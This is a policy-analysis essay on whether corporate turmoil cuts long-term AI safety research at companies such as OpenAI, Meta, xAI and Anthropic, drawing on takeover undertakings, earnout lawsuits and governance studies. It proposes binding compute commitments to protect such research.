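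### Meta's research laboratory

Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory does long-term research, though mostly not on safety. It went through two reorganisations in 2025. In May, Meta split its AI organisation into smaller teams to develop products faster, but kept FAIR separate and cut no jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). One FAIR team, which worked on multimedia, moved to a new group called AGI Foundations.

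Over the summer Meta hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, as its AI chief and put its existing AI unit into a new organisation under him. In October it cut about 600 jobs in FAIR, product teams and infrastructure. The Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that Meta's new superintelligence lab was not affected and was still hiring. Wang wrote in a memo, quoted by Fortune (2025), that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

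FAIR survived a reorganisation under existing leaders and lost staff in the next one, under Wang, an outsider. This fits Cummings and Knott's finding that research productivity declines more under outside chief executives, though Wang was not chief executive and two reorganisations are weak evidence. FAIR, too, had often competed with product teams for compute before the cuts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations*.

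Meta had also cut research in 2022, a calmer year. When it laid off 13% of its workforce that November, it eliminated a 50-person machine-learning research team called Probability, according to VentureBeat. The team did not work on safety, but the case shows that general layoffs can affect a research group far more than the company as a whole.

### xAI and Thinking Machines Lab

Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk had started xAI with 11 co-founders. According to the list in *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), four of them left before the SpaceX deal. The other seven had reportedly left by 28 March.

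The timing suggests the deal contributed, but there were other reasons to leave. The Next Web mentions tensions over demands for better models. Musk said xAI had dismissed some people so it could work faster, and wrote in March that the company "was not built right first time around", according to Fortune (2026). Some departures may therefore have been part of the restructuring rather than a reaction to it.

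xAI had little safety research for the turmoil to damage. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, citing two people, that the safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, when some rivals had dozens. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures in early December, two months before SpaceX bought the company. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left the week after the purchase.

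xAI then tried to hire more safety staff, but a scandal over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok, is a likelier reason than the change of owner. One of the new jobs was to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, which is product safety. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. If that is true, xAI would probably have done little long-term safety research even in quieter years.

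Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI, is also a poor test. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 the company parted with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Soumith Chintala replaced Zoph, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). Murati reportedly told staff that the reason for Zoph's departure was "unethical conduct", but OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share those concerns.

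*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) suggests that higher pay elsewhere, scarce chips and an unclear product plan may have led people to leave Thinking Machines. Any of these could also lead safety researchers to leave a company, even without a fight over who controls it. But Thinking Machines had no publicly known long-term safety team, so the departures are not direct evidence of what happens to such a team.

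### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic has been under a lot of strain without a change of control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, still lists co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei as chief executive and president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since become a public company worth $1 trillion and lost allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

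In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute threatened Anthropic's business but did not change its owners or leaders.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. By then OpenAI had been through a boardroom fight and a change of legal form, and Anthropic neither. Public resignations over safety are therefore not a reliable sign of governance turmoil.

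Evidence that Anthropic's long-term research shrank is weak. Finke found that the safety share of its publications fell, but his count missed many posts on a separate website. In 2026, Anthropic also published work by Wen and colleagues on supervising a strong model with a weak one, so at least that line of research continued. The publication does not show that this research kept its share of the company's fast-growing compute.

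Financial pressure could still change this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will have to get most of the difference from sales or investors. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down in the filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This wording is only an early warning, because a company may describe itself cautiously to investors without cutting any research.

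Anthropic is also a flawed comparison for OpenAI because it hired some of the people OpenAI lost. If a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the gap in size between their safety teams widens by two, though OpenAI has lost only one person.

### Where the researchers went

Jan Leike's research on supervising strong models with weak ones continued at Anthropic. The gap between OpenAI's 2023 paper and Anthropic's 2026 report doesn't measure how long the work was delayed, since Leike may have worked on the problem without publishing or chosen to do something else first.

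John Schulman led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines in February 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and also went to Thinking Machines. By January 2026 the company had released one product, a tool for adapting existing models, and had published several papers and posts about training methods. Schulman and Weng may have done safety research there that outsiders cannot see, but no safety programme like the ones they left had become public.

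A study of careers would count both as people who changed employers and stayed in the field. In their effect on long-term safety research, they may be more like the inventors who stopped patenting.

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024. Kahn and Goldman write that Sutskever had said the company might not release a product until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. That plan sounds like long-term safety research on a larger scale than Superalignment, but as of January 2026 the company had said almost nothing about what it was building, so outsiders could not tell how much of it was safety research.

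Of these four leaders, only Leike has visibly continued the same kind of work. Four famous people are a poor sample of everyone who left, and less senior researchers may have found it easier to continue because companies were not seeking them to run something else.

Some people keep working on the subject after they leave a company but lose access to its internal systems. Chowdhury became a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center but could no longer study Twitter's algorithms from inside the company. A former xAI engineer, who alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns, now leads an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). A think tank can do useful policy work, but it does not have access to a frontier company's unreleased models.

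### Comparing the numbers

Few companies reveal how many people work on safety. The available figures come from very different sources.

| Team | Reported size or growth | Period | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, long-term safety | Up 39%, then up 37% | 2023, then January to about August 2024 | Members of the team |
| OpenAI, AGI safety | From about 30 people to about 16 | January to August 2024 | Kokotajlo, partly from memory |
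| xAI, safety | Two or three people | Most of 2025 | Two anonymous people |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | From about 30 people to seven, then none | 2020 to March 2023 | Platformer's reporting |

The first two rows are only roughly comparable because they define safety staff differently. In about the same months of 2024, Google's team grew by 37% and OpenAI's shrank by 47%. Both companies faced the same demand for AI researchers, so a general shortage of talent cannot explain the difference. The cause was probably specific to OpenAI, but it could have been the boardroom fight, older disagreements over safety or the company's turn towards products.

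Publications are even harder to compare, since Finke's count compared two companies' blog posts with DeepMind's papers, which usually take much more work. No other company seems to have given a compute figure comparable to OpenAI's 20% pledge, and even that pledge could be read in several ways.

### Four groups of cases

| | Long-term safety research | Ethics teams | Other research |
|---|---|---|---|
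| **Turmoil and a cut** | OpenAI, 2024 | Twitter, 2022 | Meta's FAIR, October 2025 |
| **Turmoil, no known cut** | Google, 2023 | | Meta's FAIR, May 2025 |
| **A cut without turmoil** | Google DeepMind by 2026 (a partial shift to current models) | Meta, 2022 and 2023; Microsoft, 2023 | Meta's Probability team, 2022 |
| **Neither** | Anthropic to late 2026 | | |

Some of these placements are debatable. The May 2025 reorganisation at Meta was fairly mild, and Google DeepMind may do more long-term research than before in absolute terms, even though its priorities have shifted. xAI and Thinking Machines are missing because neither had a publicly known long-term safety programme.

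OpenAI's pattern has not yet appeared at another company with such a programme. But the first column has only two cases of turmoil, and a cut followed one of them. Even if the two were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often turmoil leads to a cut would run from 1% to 99%.

The ethics teams are a larger group, and three of the four closures came without turmoil. Turmoil may still make closure more likely. News outlets report when a company closes a team, not when it keeps one for another year, and nobody has counted the calm years. As a hypothetical example, large AI companies could have had 30 calm years between them, with a closure in three, and two years of turmoil, with a closure in one. The yearly risk of closure would then be 10% in calm times and 50% in turmoil.

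The race to release products may also cause both the turmoil and the cuts to safety staff. Google merged its laboratories to keep up with competitors, and Microsoft shrank its ethics team to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Turmoil and cuts could therefore occur together without one causing the other.

The cases without a known cut are the least certain. Outsiders learned that Superalignment was short of compute after the team had closed, when six people anonymously told a reporter. In April 2024 OpenAI would still have appeared in the second row, with a named team, well-known leaders and a recent paper. Google's and Anthropic's safety teams could also be short of compute, or have more than they can use, and outsiders could not tell which from their publications.

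## Binding promises to protect research

OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute was so vague that even the researchers it was meant to help could not prove the company had broken it. After a boardroom fight, new managers can use such vagueness to cut a programme without announcing a change of policy. A contract is harder to escape because it binds the company, not just the chief executive who signed it.

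A promise of research resources needs a defined quantity, a fixed period and an agreed way to measure delivery. It also needs a remedy if the company fails to deliver, and someone outside management with the right to enforce it. The enforcer and the remedy matter most after turmoil, when the people who made the promise may have left and their successors may want the resources for something else.

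### Undertakings and intentions in British takeovers

When the American food company Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010, it said it could keep Cadbury's Somerdale factory open, but soon after winning control it said it could not. The Takeover Panel, which regulates takeovers of British public companies, publicly criticised Kraft. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Committed to the Deal*, the Panel accepted that Kraft had believed its statement but ruled that the belief had no reasonable basis, because Kraft did not know the details of Cadbury's own plans to close the factory.

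The Panel now separates two kinds of statement, under rules it set out in *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014). A post-offer intention statement only has to be accurate and reasonable when the company makes it. A company that changes its mind within 12 months must consult the Panel and explain itself publicly, but the change alone does not break the rules. A post-offer undertaking binds the company for the period it specifies.

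An undertaking must be precise enough for an outsider to judge whether the company has kept it. The Takeover Panel rejected a suggestion that companies need only make "all reasonable efforts". It also refused to allow exceptions for a "material change of circumstances" or for directors' "fiduciary duties", their legal duties to the company. A company can reserve an exception for events outside its control that make compliance impossible, such as a flood, but not for events that merely make it harder. It needs the Panel's consent before using any exception.

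The Panel can make the company pay for an independent supervisor and can ask a court to order compliance. It prefers to act before a company breaks an undertaking, because a court may find it difficult to undo the damage afterwards. A research team would be especially hard for a court to put back together once its members have taken other jobs.

### Pfizer's letter and SoftBank's undertakings

The Panel wrote these rules in response to the American drug company Pfizer's attempt to buy its British rival AstraZeneca in 2014, according to Davis Polk's *UK Takeover Panel Consultation on Post-Offer Undertakings and Statements of Intention* (2014). In a letter to the prime minister, Pfizer (2014) promised to complete AstraZeneca's new research campus in Cambridge and keep at least 20% of the combined company's R&D workforce in Britain. The promises would last at least five years, but Pfizer kept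 the right to adjust them "should circumstances significantly change".

Pfizer could also reduce the total from which the 20% was calculated. Its chief executive, Ian Read, admitted to members of parliament that the combined company would spend less on R&D, as Times Higher Education's *Pfizer takeover bid* reports. If the company had cut its researchers from 10,000 to 6,000, the number it had to keep in Britain would have fallen from 2,000 to 1,200. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, called the commitments vague and wanted them to last at least ten years. It noted that the "key scientific leadership" Pfizer promised to base in Britain could mean one or two executives.

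Nobody found out whether Pfizer would have kept its word, because AstraZeneca's board rejected Pfizer's final proposal and the company gave up in May 2014. Two years later, the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge, and became the first bidder to give unconditional undertakings under the new rules, according to *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court* (Thornton, 2016).

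| | Pfizer and AstraZeneca, 2014 | SoftBank and Arm, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | At least 20% of combined R&D staff in Britain | At least double Arm's British staff of 1,749 |
| Period | At least five years | Five years |
| Exceptions | A significant change in circumstances | None |
| Monitoring | None in the letter | Yearly reports and an independent supervisor |
| Outcome | The bid failed | More than 3,500 British staff in 2021, then about 2,800 in 2022 |

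SoftBank also promised to protect the share of technical staff. According to City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*, SoftBank had to maintain the existing 76.7%, while Herbert Smith Freehills, which advised the Panel on the undertakings, gives a minimum of 70%. SoftBank's promise to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge was weaker than it sounded. The court that approved the takeover noted that Arm only needed a presence there that it "designated" as its headquarters. It did not have to hold board meetings there.

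The staffing target applied at the end of the five years, so SoftBank could leave much of the hiring until late. *Arm committed to hire 490 UK staff by September next year* (Manners, 2020) reports that Arm still needed 490 more British staff in October 2020, with about a year left. That was 28% of the required increase. UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank's 2016 pledge* (2022) reports that Arm met the target.

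Arm's worldwide staff peaked at 6,950 in September 2021, the month the undertakings expired, and the company announced job cuts the following March. The City A.M. headline *Chip designer Arm's workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise* is misleading because Arm had cut about 700 of its 3,500 British jobs, or 20%, which was about 40% of the jobs it had added since the takeover.

The end of the undertakings probably did not cause the job cuts in Britain, though it did allow Arm to make them. Arm was restructuring everywhere after the chip company Nvidia abandoned a plan to buy it, and it also cut about 550 of its roughly 3,450 jobs outside Britain, or 16%. Arm still had 60% more British staff in 2022 than before the takeover, although nobody knows how many it would have hired without the promise.

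Companies have used such undertakings in only a handful of takeovers, according to The In-House Lawyer's *State your intentions*. They are voluntary, and bidders mainly offer them when they need political support. The Code would not cover a takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American companies, or a boardroom dispute at any company.

### Drug contracts that pay for milestones

Private contracts can bind American buyers. When a drug or medical device company buys a smaller one, nobody knows whether the smaller company's unfinished products will work, so the buyer often pays part of the price only if those products reach agreed milestones, such as a successful trial or regulatory approval. Lawyers call these payments earnouts. Sellers worry that the buyer will save money by neglecting the products, so they usually ask it to promise "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract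 then defines.

Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, in April 2019 for $3.4 billion upfront, plus further payments if the robots reached certain milestones. It promised to put as much effort into them as into its own "priority" devices with similar prospects. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the company had broken this promise on a robot called iPlatform. Thompson Coburn's *Lessons from recent decisions on earnout disputes* (2024) reports that iPlatform had received "starkly different treatment" compared with one of Johnson & Johnson's own robots, and that another of the company's robots had benefited at iPlatform's expense. The two companies' robots overlapped, much like the buyers' and sellers' drugs that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

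The court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). Because of the word "priority", the company could not neglect the robots whenever it thought other products would be more profitable. The court also upheld a finding that Johnson & Johnson committed fraud during the negotiations.

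But the sellers lost one part of the appeal. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2026) attribute $300 million of the original award to that part in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The first iPlatform milestone depended on a particular route to regulatory approval, which the regulator then closed. The lower court had held that Johnson & Johnson should have tried a more demanding route. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the sellers could have foreseen the problem and negotiated a term to cover it. The final judgment, in January 2026, was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

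The second case involved two changes of control. Alexion, a drug company, bought Syntimmune in November 2018 for $400 million, plus up to $800 million tied to eight milestones. It promised seven years of "commercially reasonable efforts" on Syntimmune's main drug, a standard the Delaware Court of Chancery would judge by what similar companies would do. Alexion gave the drug a lower priority soon after the purchase. After AstraZeneca bought Alexion, the programme was ended in December 2021 to concentrate on launching ten other products, according to Troutman Pepper (2024).

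Alexion's promise still bound the company after it changed owners, and in 2024 the court found that Alexion had breached the promise by ending the programme. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach* (2025) explains that Alexion could not use its own priorities as an excuse because the contract used an outside standard.

To set the damages, the court multiplied each lost payment by the chance that the drug would have earned it. Suppose two milestones pay $100 million each. If the drug has a 50% chance of reaching the first, and then a 40% chance of reaching the second, the sellers have lost $50 million plus $20 million. Long-term safety research rarely has such payments attached, so a court would struggle to calculate damages for its loss.

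These standards would also be hard to apply to safety research. A company that neglected all its safety teams equally might satisfy a promise to follow its own usual practice. An outside standard requires comparison with similar companies, and only a few companies do this research. Even a well-defined efforts clause leaves managers some freedom. The court found no breach over Monarch, another Auris robot, although Johnson & Johnson had "diminished aspects" of that programme in favour of others.

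More importantly, damages compensate the sellers without restarting the research. The ruling on damages came three and a half years after Alexion stopped work on the drug. In the Auris case, the sellers asked for another chance to argue that the court should order Johnson & Johnson to carry out its promise. The Supreme Court refused to consider the request because they had raised it only in a footnote.

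### Promises at AI companies since 2025

No AI company appears to have published a commitment in 2025 or 2026 that meets all five conditions for long-term safety research, though a private contract might. Even well-regarded companies rely on policies they can change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, five months after the company removed a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

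Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. That may be a good reason to change the policy, but Anthropic needed nobody else's consent, and a new chief executive could have made the same change for worse reasons. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the policy as "designed to evolve", which is sensible for rules about uncertain risks but gives researchers little assurance about the compute they will have in four years.

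### A model clause for compute

A company could promise compute to an outside organisation, called the Beneficiary below, in terms like these:

> 1. From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, the Company will give the Programme at least 5% of its Research Compute or 8 million chip-hours each quarter, whichever is greater.
> 2. Research Compute means all processing, owned or rented, that the Company uses for anything except serving customers, measured in hours of a named reference chip.
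> 3. The Programme will use this compute only for research on scalable oversight and interpretability that no law or planned product release requires. The Company will give the Programme's researchers access to unreleased models.
> 4. An independent auditor, whom the Beneficiary chooses and the Company pays, will report to the Beneficiary every quarter.
> 5. The Company will make up any shortfall in the next quarter. If it does not, the Beneficiary may ask a court to order delivery, or to make the Company pay the market price of the missing compute to fund similar research elsewhere.
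> 6. Only an event outside the Company's control that makes delivery impossible excuses the Company. Any buyer of the Company must accept these duties.

Suppose the company uses 200 million chip-hours for research in a quarter, or about 91,000 chips running continuously. The programme should receive 5% of that, or 10 million chip-hours. If it gets only seven million, the company owes it three million more in the next quarter. At an invented price of $3 an hour, failing to deliver those hours would cost $9 million. If the company's research compute fell to 120 million chip-hours, 5% would be six million, so the minimum of eight million would apply.

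Measuring compute every quarter prevents the company from leaving most of it until the final year, as one reading of OpenAI's pledge would have allowed. If the remedy for a breach is money, a company racing to build its next model might willingly pay $9 million to keep three million chip-hours. Outside researchers could rent chips with the money but would not have access to the company's unreleased models. A court order would therefore protect the research better, if the Beneficiary could get one quickly enough.

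### Who would enforce it

Researchers know the most about missing compute but may be afraid to sue their employer. Kahn's sources at OpenAI would not even give their names. Sellers of a laboratory could enforce a clause in the sale contract, as former shareholders of Auris and Syntimmune did through professional representatives. But those shareholders were owed money, whereas sellers of an AI laboratory might not want to spend years in court over research that earns them nothing.

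A university or safety charity would have more reason to enforce the clause. If it paid for some of the researchers in return for the company's promise, the arrangement would be an ordinary contract. Under English law, a company can also bind itself through a deed poll, which the beneficiaries can enforce even if they gave nothing in return. An agreement with a state attorney general would instead let a public official enforce the promise.

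The Beneficiary should have to approve any change to the clause. Pfizer's board passed a formal resolution endorsing its promises to Britain, but the same board could have revoked it later. If an AI company's board can amend its compute promise on its own, the directors who win a boardroom fight can cancel it.

The promise also needs to bind a future buyer. Under the Takeover Panel's rules, an undertaking from the company being bought binds the buyer only if the buyer adopts it, but an undertaking from the buyer still binds the buyer if the buyer is later acquired. An AI laboratory negotiating a sale should therefore have the buyer sign the clause.

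### Relabelling other work as safety

SoftBank could count staff from Allinea Software, a company that Arm bought, towards its target. It could also count people it transferred to Arm from elsewhere in SoftBank, according to ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*. Neither the acquisition nor the transfers necessarily created new jobs in Britain.

A company can relabel computing resources more easily than people. The Decoder reported that in 2024 Sam Altman restated OpenAI's pledge as at least 20% of its computing resources for "safety measures". Under that wording, OpenAI could keep its promise by using the resources for content filters, pre-release tests and monitoring its own AI agents.

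The model clause excludes work that a law or a product release requires, but some projects will be hard to classify. An auditor could check a random sample of 20 computing jobs each quarter, with larger jobs more likely to be selected. If 30% of the programme's compute went to product work, the sample would miss it entirely about 0.1% of the time (0.7²⁰). If only 5% did, the sample would miss it about a third of the time. These figures hold only if the auditor can recognise product work, which requires understanding the research as well as the records.

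The company could also shrink the total by classifying research as customer service, just as Pfizer could have met its 20% promise with fewer researchers. The minimum of eight million hours would limit the damage, but would become less useful as the company grew.

### When the research turns out badly

A binding promise can keep compute committed to a failing programme. For instance, a clause that reserved compute for sparse autoencoders might have kept Google DeepMind's researchers working on them despite the disappointing results. The contract should therefore name a broad problem and let researchers choose how to work on it.

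Promising a fixed percentage of compute can also become very expensive. At $3 an hour, 10 million chip-hours a quarter cost $120 million a year. If that were 5% of the company's research compute in the first year, and the total tripled every year at the same prices, 5% would cost about $9.7 billion in the fifth year. A small team might be unable to use that much, and guaranteed compute could make it complacent, as critics of job security warn that secure jobs do to workers.

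The contract could let the company take back compute if a panel of outside scientists agreed that the programme could not use it well. This decision should not be left to the programme's leaders, who have reasons to defend their own projects, or to managers who want the chips for the next model. The company may also need to borrow the compute in an emergency, such as an escape by one of its models, but the contract should set a date for returning it.

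A longer promise gives more protection but makes mistakes more harmful. The Takeover Panel expected undertakings of more than five years to be very rare, while the Royal Society wanted at least ten years from Pfizer. One compromise is to sign for five years and extend the contract by a year every January. New managers could refuse to extend it, but the researchers would still have at least four years of guaranteed compute, enough to finish a programme as long as the one OpenAI planned in 2023.

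## Ownership, boards and outside funding as protection

A compute contract protects only what its terms cover. Owners, directors and outside funders can also respond to events that nobody foresaw, though they may choose not to. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company in November 2023, but OpenAI still closed its main long-term safety team six months later.

Long-term safety research depends most on who controls budgets and compute. The power to choose directors or withhold a model from release affects it only indirectly. Outside assessors and whistleblowers can reveal that a company has cut a programme but cannot restore it.

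### Defences against takeover

If fear of a takeover makes managers cut long-term investment, as Stein argued, then making takeovers harder should help research. Many American states passed laws against hostile bids in the 1980s and early 1990s. A typical law stopped a buyer from merging with the target for several years unless the target's board agreed.

Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, found the opposite of what Stein's argument predicts. Companies incorporated in states that passed anti-takeover laws later obtained fewer patents, and fewer citations per patent, than those incorporated elsewhere. Most of the decline came two or more years after a law passed, which Atanassov takes as a sign that the law caused it. The decline was smaller at companies with large shareholders or strong competition. This fits the quiet-life objection, because managers who faced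 little other pressure had the most freedom to relax.

However, the laws may not have made takeovers much harder. Many companies already had, or could quickly adopt, a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a hostile buyer's stake passes a set limit. This shrinks the buyer's stake and makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. If 80 of 100 companies in a state already have a pill that the courts will uphold, a new law affects at most the other 20.

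Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that the effect of an antitakeover law depends on the state's other laws, the company's own defences and important court decisions. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, so for those companies the timing was not accidental. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these factors, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws consistently affected companies. Atanassov's result is therefore weak evidence that protection from takeovers harms research.

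Chemmanur and Tian (2018), in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?*, studied individual companies' takeover defences instead of state laws. Shareholders sometimes vote on whether their company should give up a defence. A company where 50.5% vote in favour is probably much like one where 49.5% do, but the proposal passes only in the first company. Comparing companies just above and just below 50% is therefore close to a randomised experiment.

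Chemmanur and Tian drew their sample from 3,474 listed companies between 1990 and 2006. Companies where a proposal narrowly passed had fewer patents and citations over the next three years than those where one narrowly failed. The difference disappeared when they repeated the test with made-up vote thresholds. It was larger at companies that outsiders found hard to judge and at those facing more competition. Both descriptions fit AI companies.

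This is better evidence than a comparison of states, but it applies only to companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided. Most such votes are also advisory, so some boards may have kept their defences after losing. In that case, the result understates the effect of removing a defence.

Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian, in *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. Their model predicts that companies innovate most when takeovers are either unhindered or almost impossible, and least when takeover pressure is moderate. But they tested it with the same kind of state laws, so Karpoff and Wittry's objection applies to their test too.

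The benefits of a takeover defence may also fade. *Corporate takeover defenses* (2022), a later review by Karpoff and Wittry, concludes that the costs and benefits vary between companies and over a company's life. A defence that lets a young company finish its research could shelter complacent managers 20 years later.

The bigger problem for long-term safety research is that takeover defences protect managers, who remain free to cut the research. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company sold shares to the public, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). They have little to fear from a hostile bid, so the takeover threat that Stein gives as a reason for cutting long-term work is weak in their case. Competition and the cost of chips could still lead them to cut it.

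### More patents from smaller budgets

Activist hedge funds buy part of a company and press its managers to change course, usually without taking control. In *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found that companies these funds targeted tightened R&D spending but obtained more patents and citations over the next five years.

Brav and colleagues attribute the improvement to putting money and inventors to better use, and to directors with more relevant expertise. This is some of the best evidence for Jensen's view that investor pressure can improve research. But activists choose their targets and may prefer companies whose research is easy to improve.

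The gains were larger at companies with more varied research, which suggests that some of them had spread their efforts too widely. A long-term safety programme could easily look like a distraction, and closing it might even raise an AI company's patents per dollar.

### Foundations as owners

Charitable foundations control several large companies in northern Europe, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes, so nobody can take over the company without the foundation's consent. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) found that Danish companies with such owners replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already doing well, which could explain part of the difference.

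A foundation can also cause turmoil. After Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly, its foundation pushed for faster change than the company's board wanted. In October 2025, the chair and the other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over as company chair. Under a new chief executive, the company had already announced about 9,000 job cuts, and that autumn it ended its cell therapy research, including work on type 1 diabetes. Weaker sales growth might have led to the same cuts under any owner, but the foundation's long-term commitment to the company did not protect every research project.

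### Genentech's bargain and DeepMind's

Roche had owned most of Genentech since 1990 and bought the rest in 2009 for about $47 billion. It combined much of the two companies' commercial work but kept Genentech's research and early development as a separate unit alongside Roche's older research organisation. The unit had its own leaders and chose its own projects, and it has stayed separate for more than 15 years. A buyer can therefore take full control of a company without merging the laboratories.

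Genentech had unusual bargaining power because its cancer drugs were earning billions of dollars and Roche risked losing the scientists it was paying for. Roche's founding family also controls most of its shareholder votes, so the company's managers were under less pressure than most to find quick savings.

Genentech's autonomy lets it choose its own research but does not protect any particular line of work. In 2024 its own leaders decided to close the cancer immunology department and merge its work with other cancer research. An autonomous AI laboratory could similarly close its scalable oversight team without pressure from its owner.

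DeepMind sought more independence after selling itself to Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years over a separate legal structure. One idea was a structure that nonprofits use, on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.

DeepMind had much less to bargain with than Genentech. It had lost money for years, and Google had recently written off about £1.1 billion of its debt. It also relied on Google for chips, so even a legally independent DeepMind would have had to ask its former owner for compute. A laboratory that wants independence should agree on the terms before it is sold, while the buyer still needs its consent.

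The failed negotiations left Google DeepMind's safety team without legal protection, but the team still grew quickly after the 2023 merger, and its sponsors, Hassabis and Legg, stayed in charge. Legal protection would matter more if they left.

### OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all its directors. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms this power. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety standards.

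In 2025 Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that the company's directors consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Because these conditions are commitments to public officials, the winners of a boardroom fight could not simply cancel them.

None of these powers directly covers the research budget. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a committee that receives briefings on safety tests and can delay a release, but it doesn't mention any authority over staff or compute. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

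| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The Foundation appoints and removes all of them | An independent trust appoints and removes four of seven |
| Stopping a release | The chief executive or a deputy decides, but the safety committee can stop it | The prospectus does not clearly say who has the final word |
| Setting budgets and compute for safety research | No known power outside management | No known power outside management |

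The committee could still use its power over releases, for example by refusing to approve a model until the company restored a safety team's compute. It would first have to argue that long-term research is part of the company's safety procedures. That argument would be easier to make for interpretability tools that the company already uses to check models than for a theory of debate that may be useful in four years.

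Such arguments also require members who understand the research. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and writes that the industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If managers give the committee staffing figures, a member with his background is more likely than most to notice that an important programme has lost its staff.

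The committee is only partly independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, which gives it more independence from shareholders than an ordinary board has. The founders' votes control the election of the other three. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

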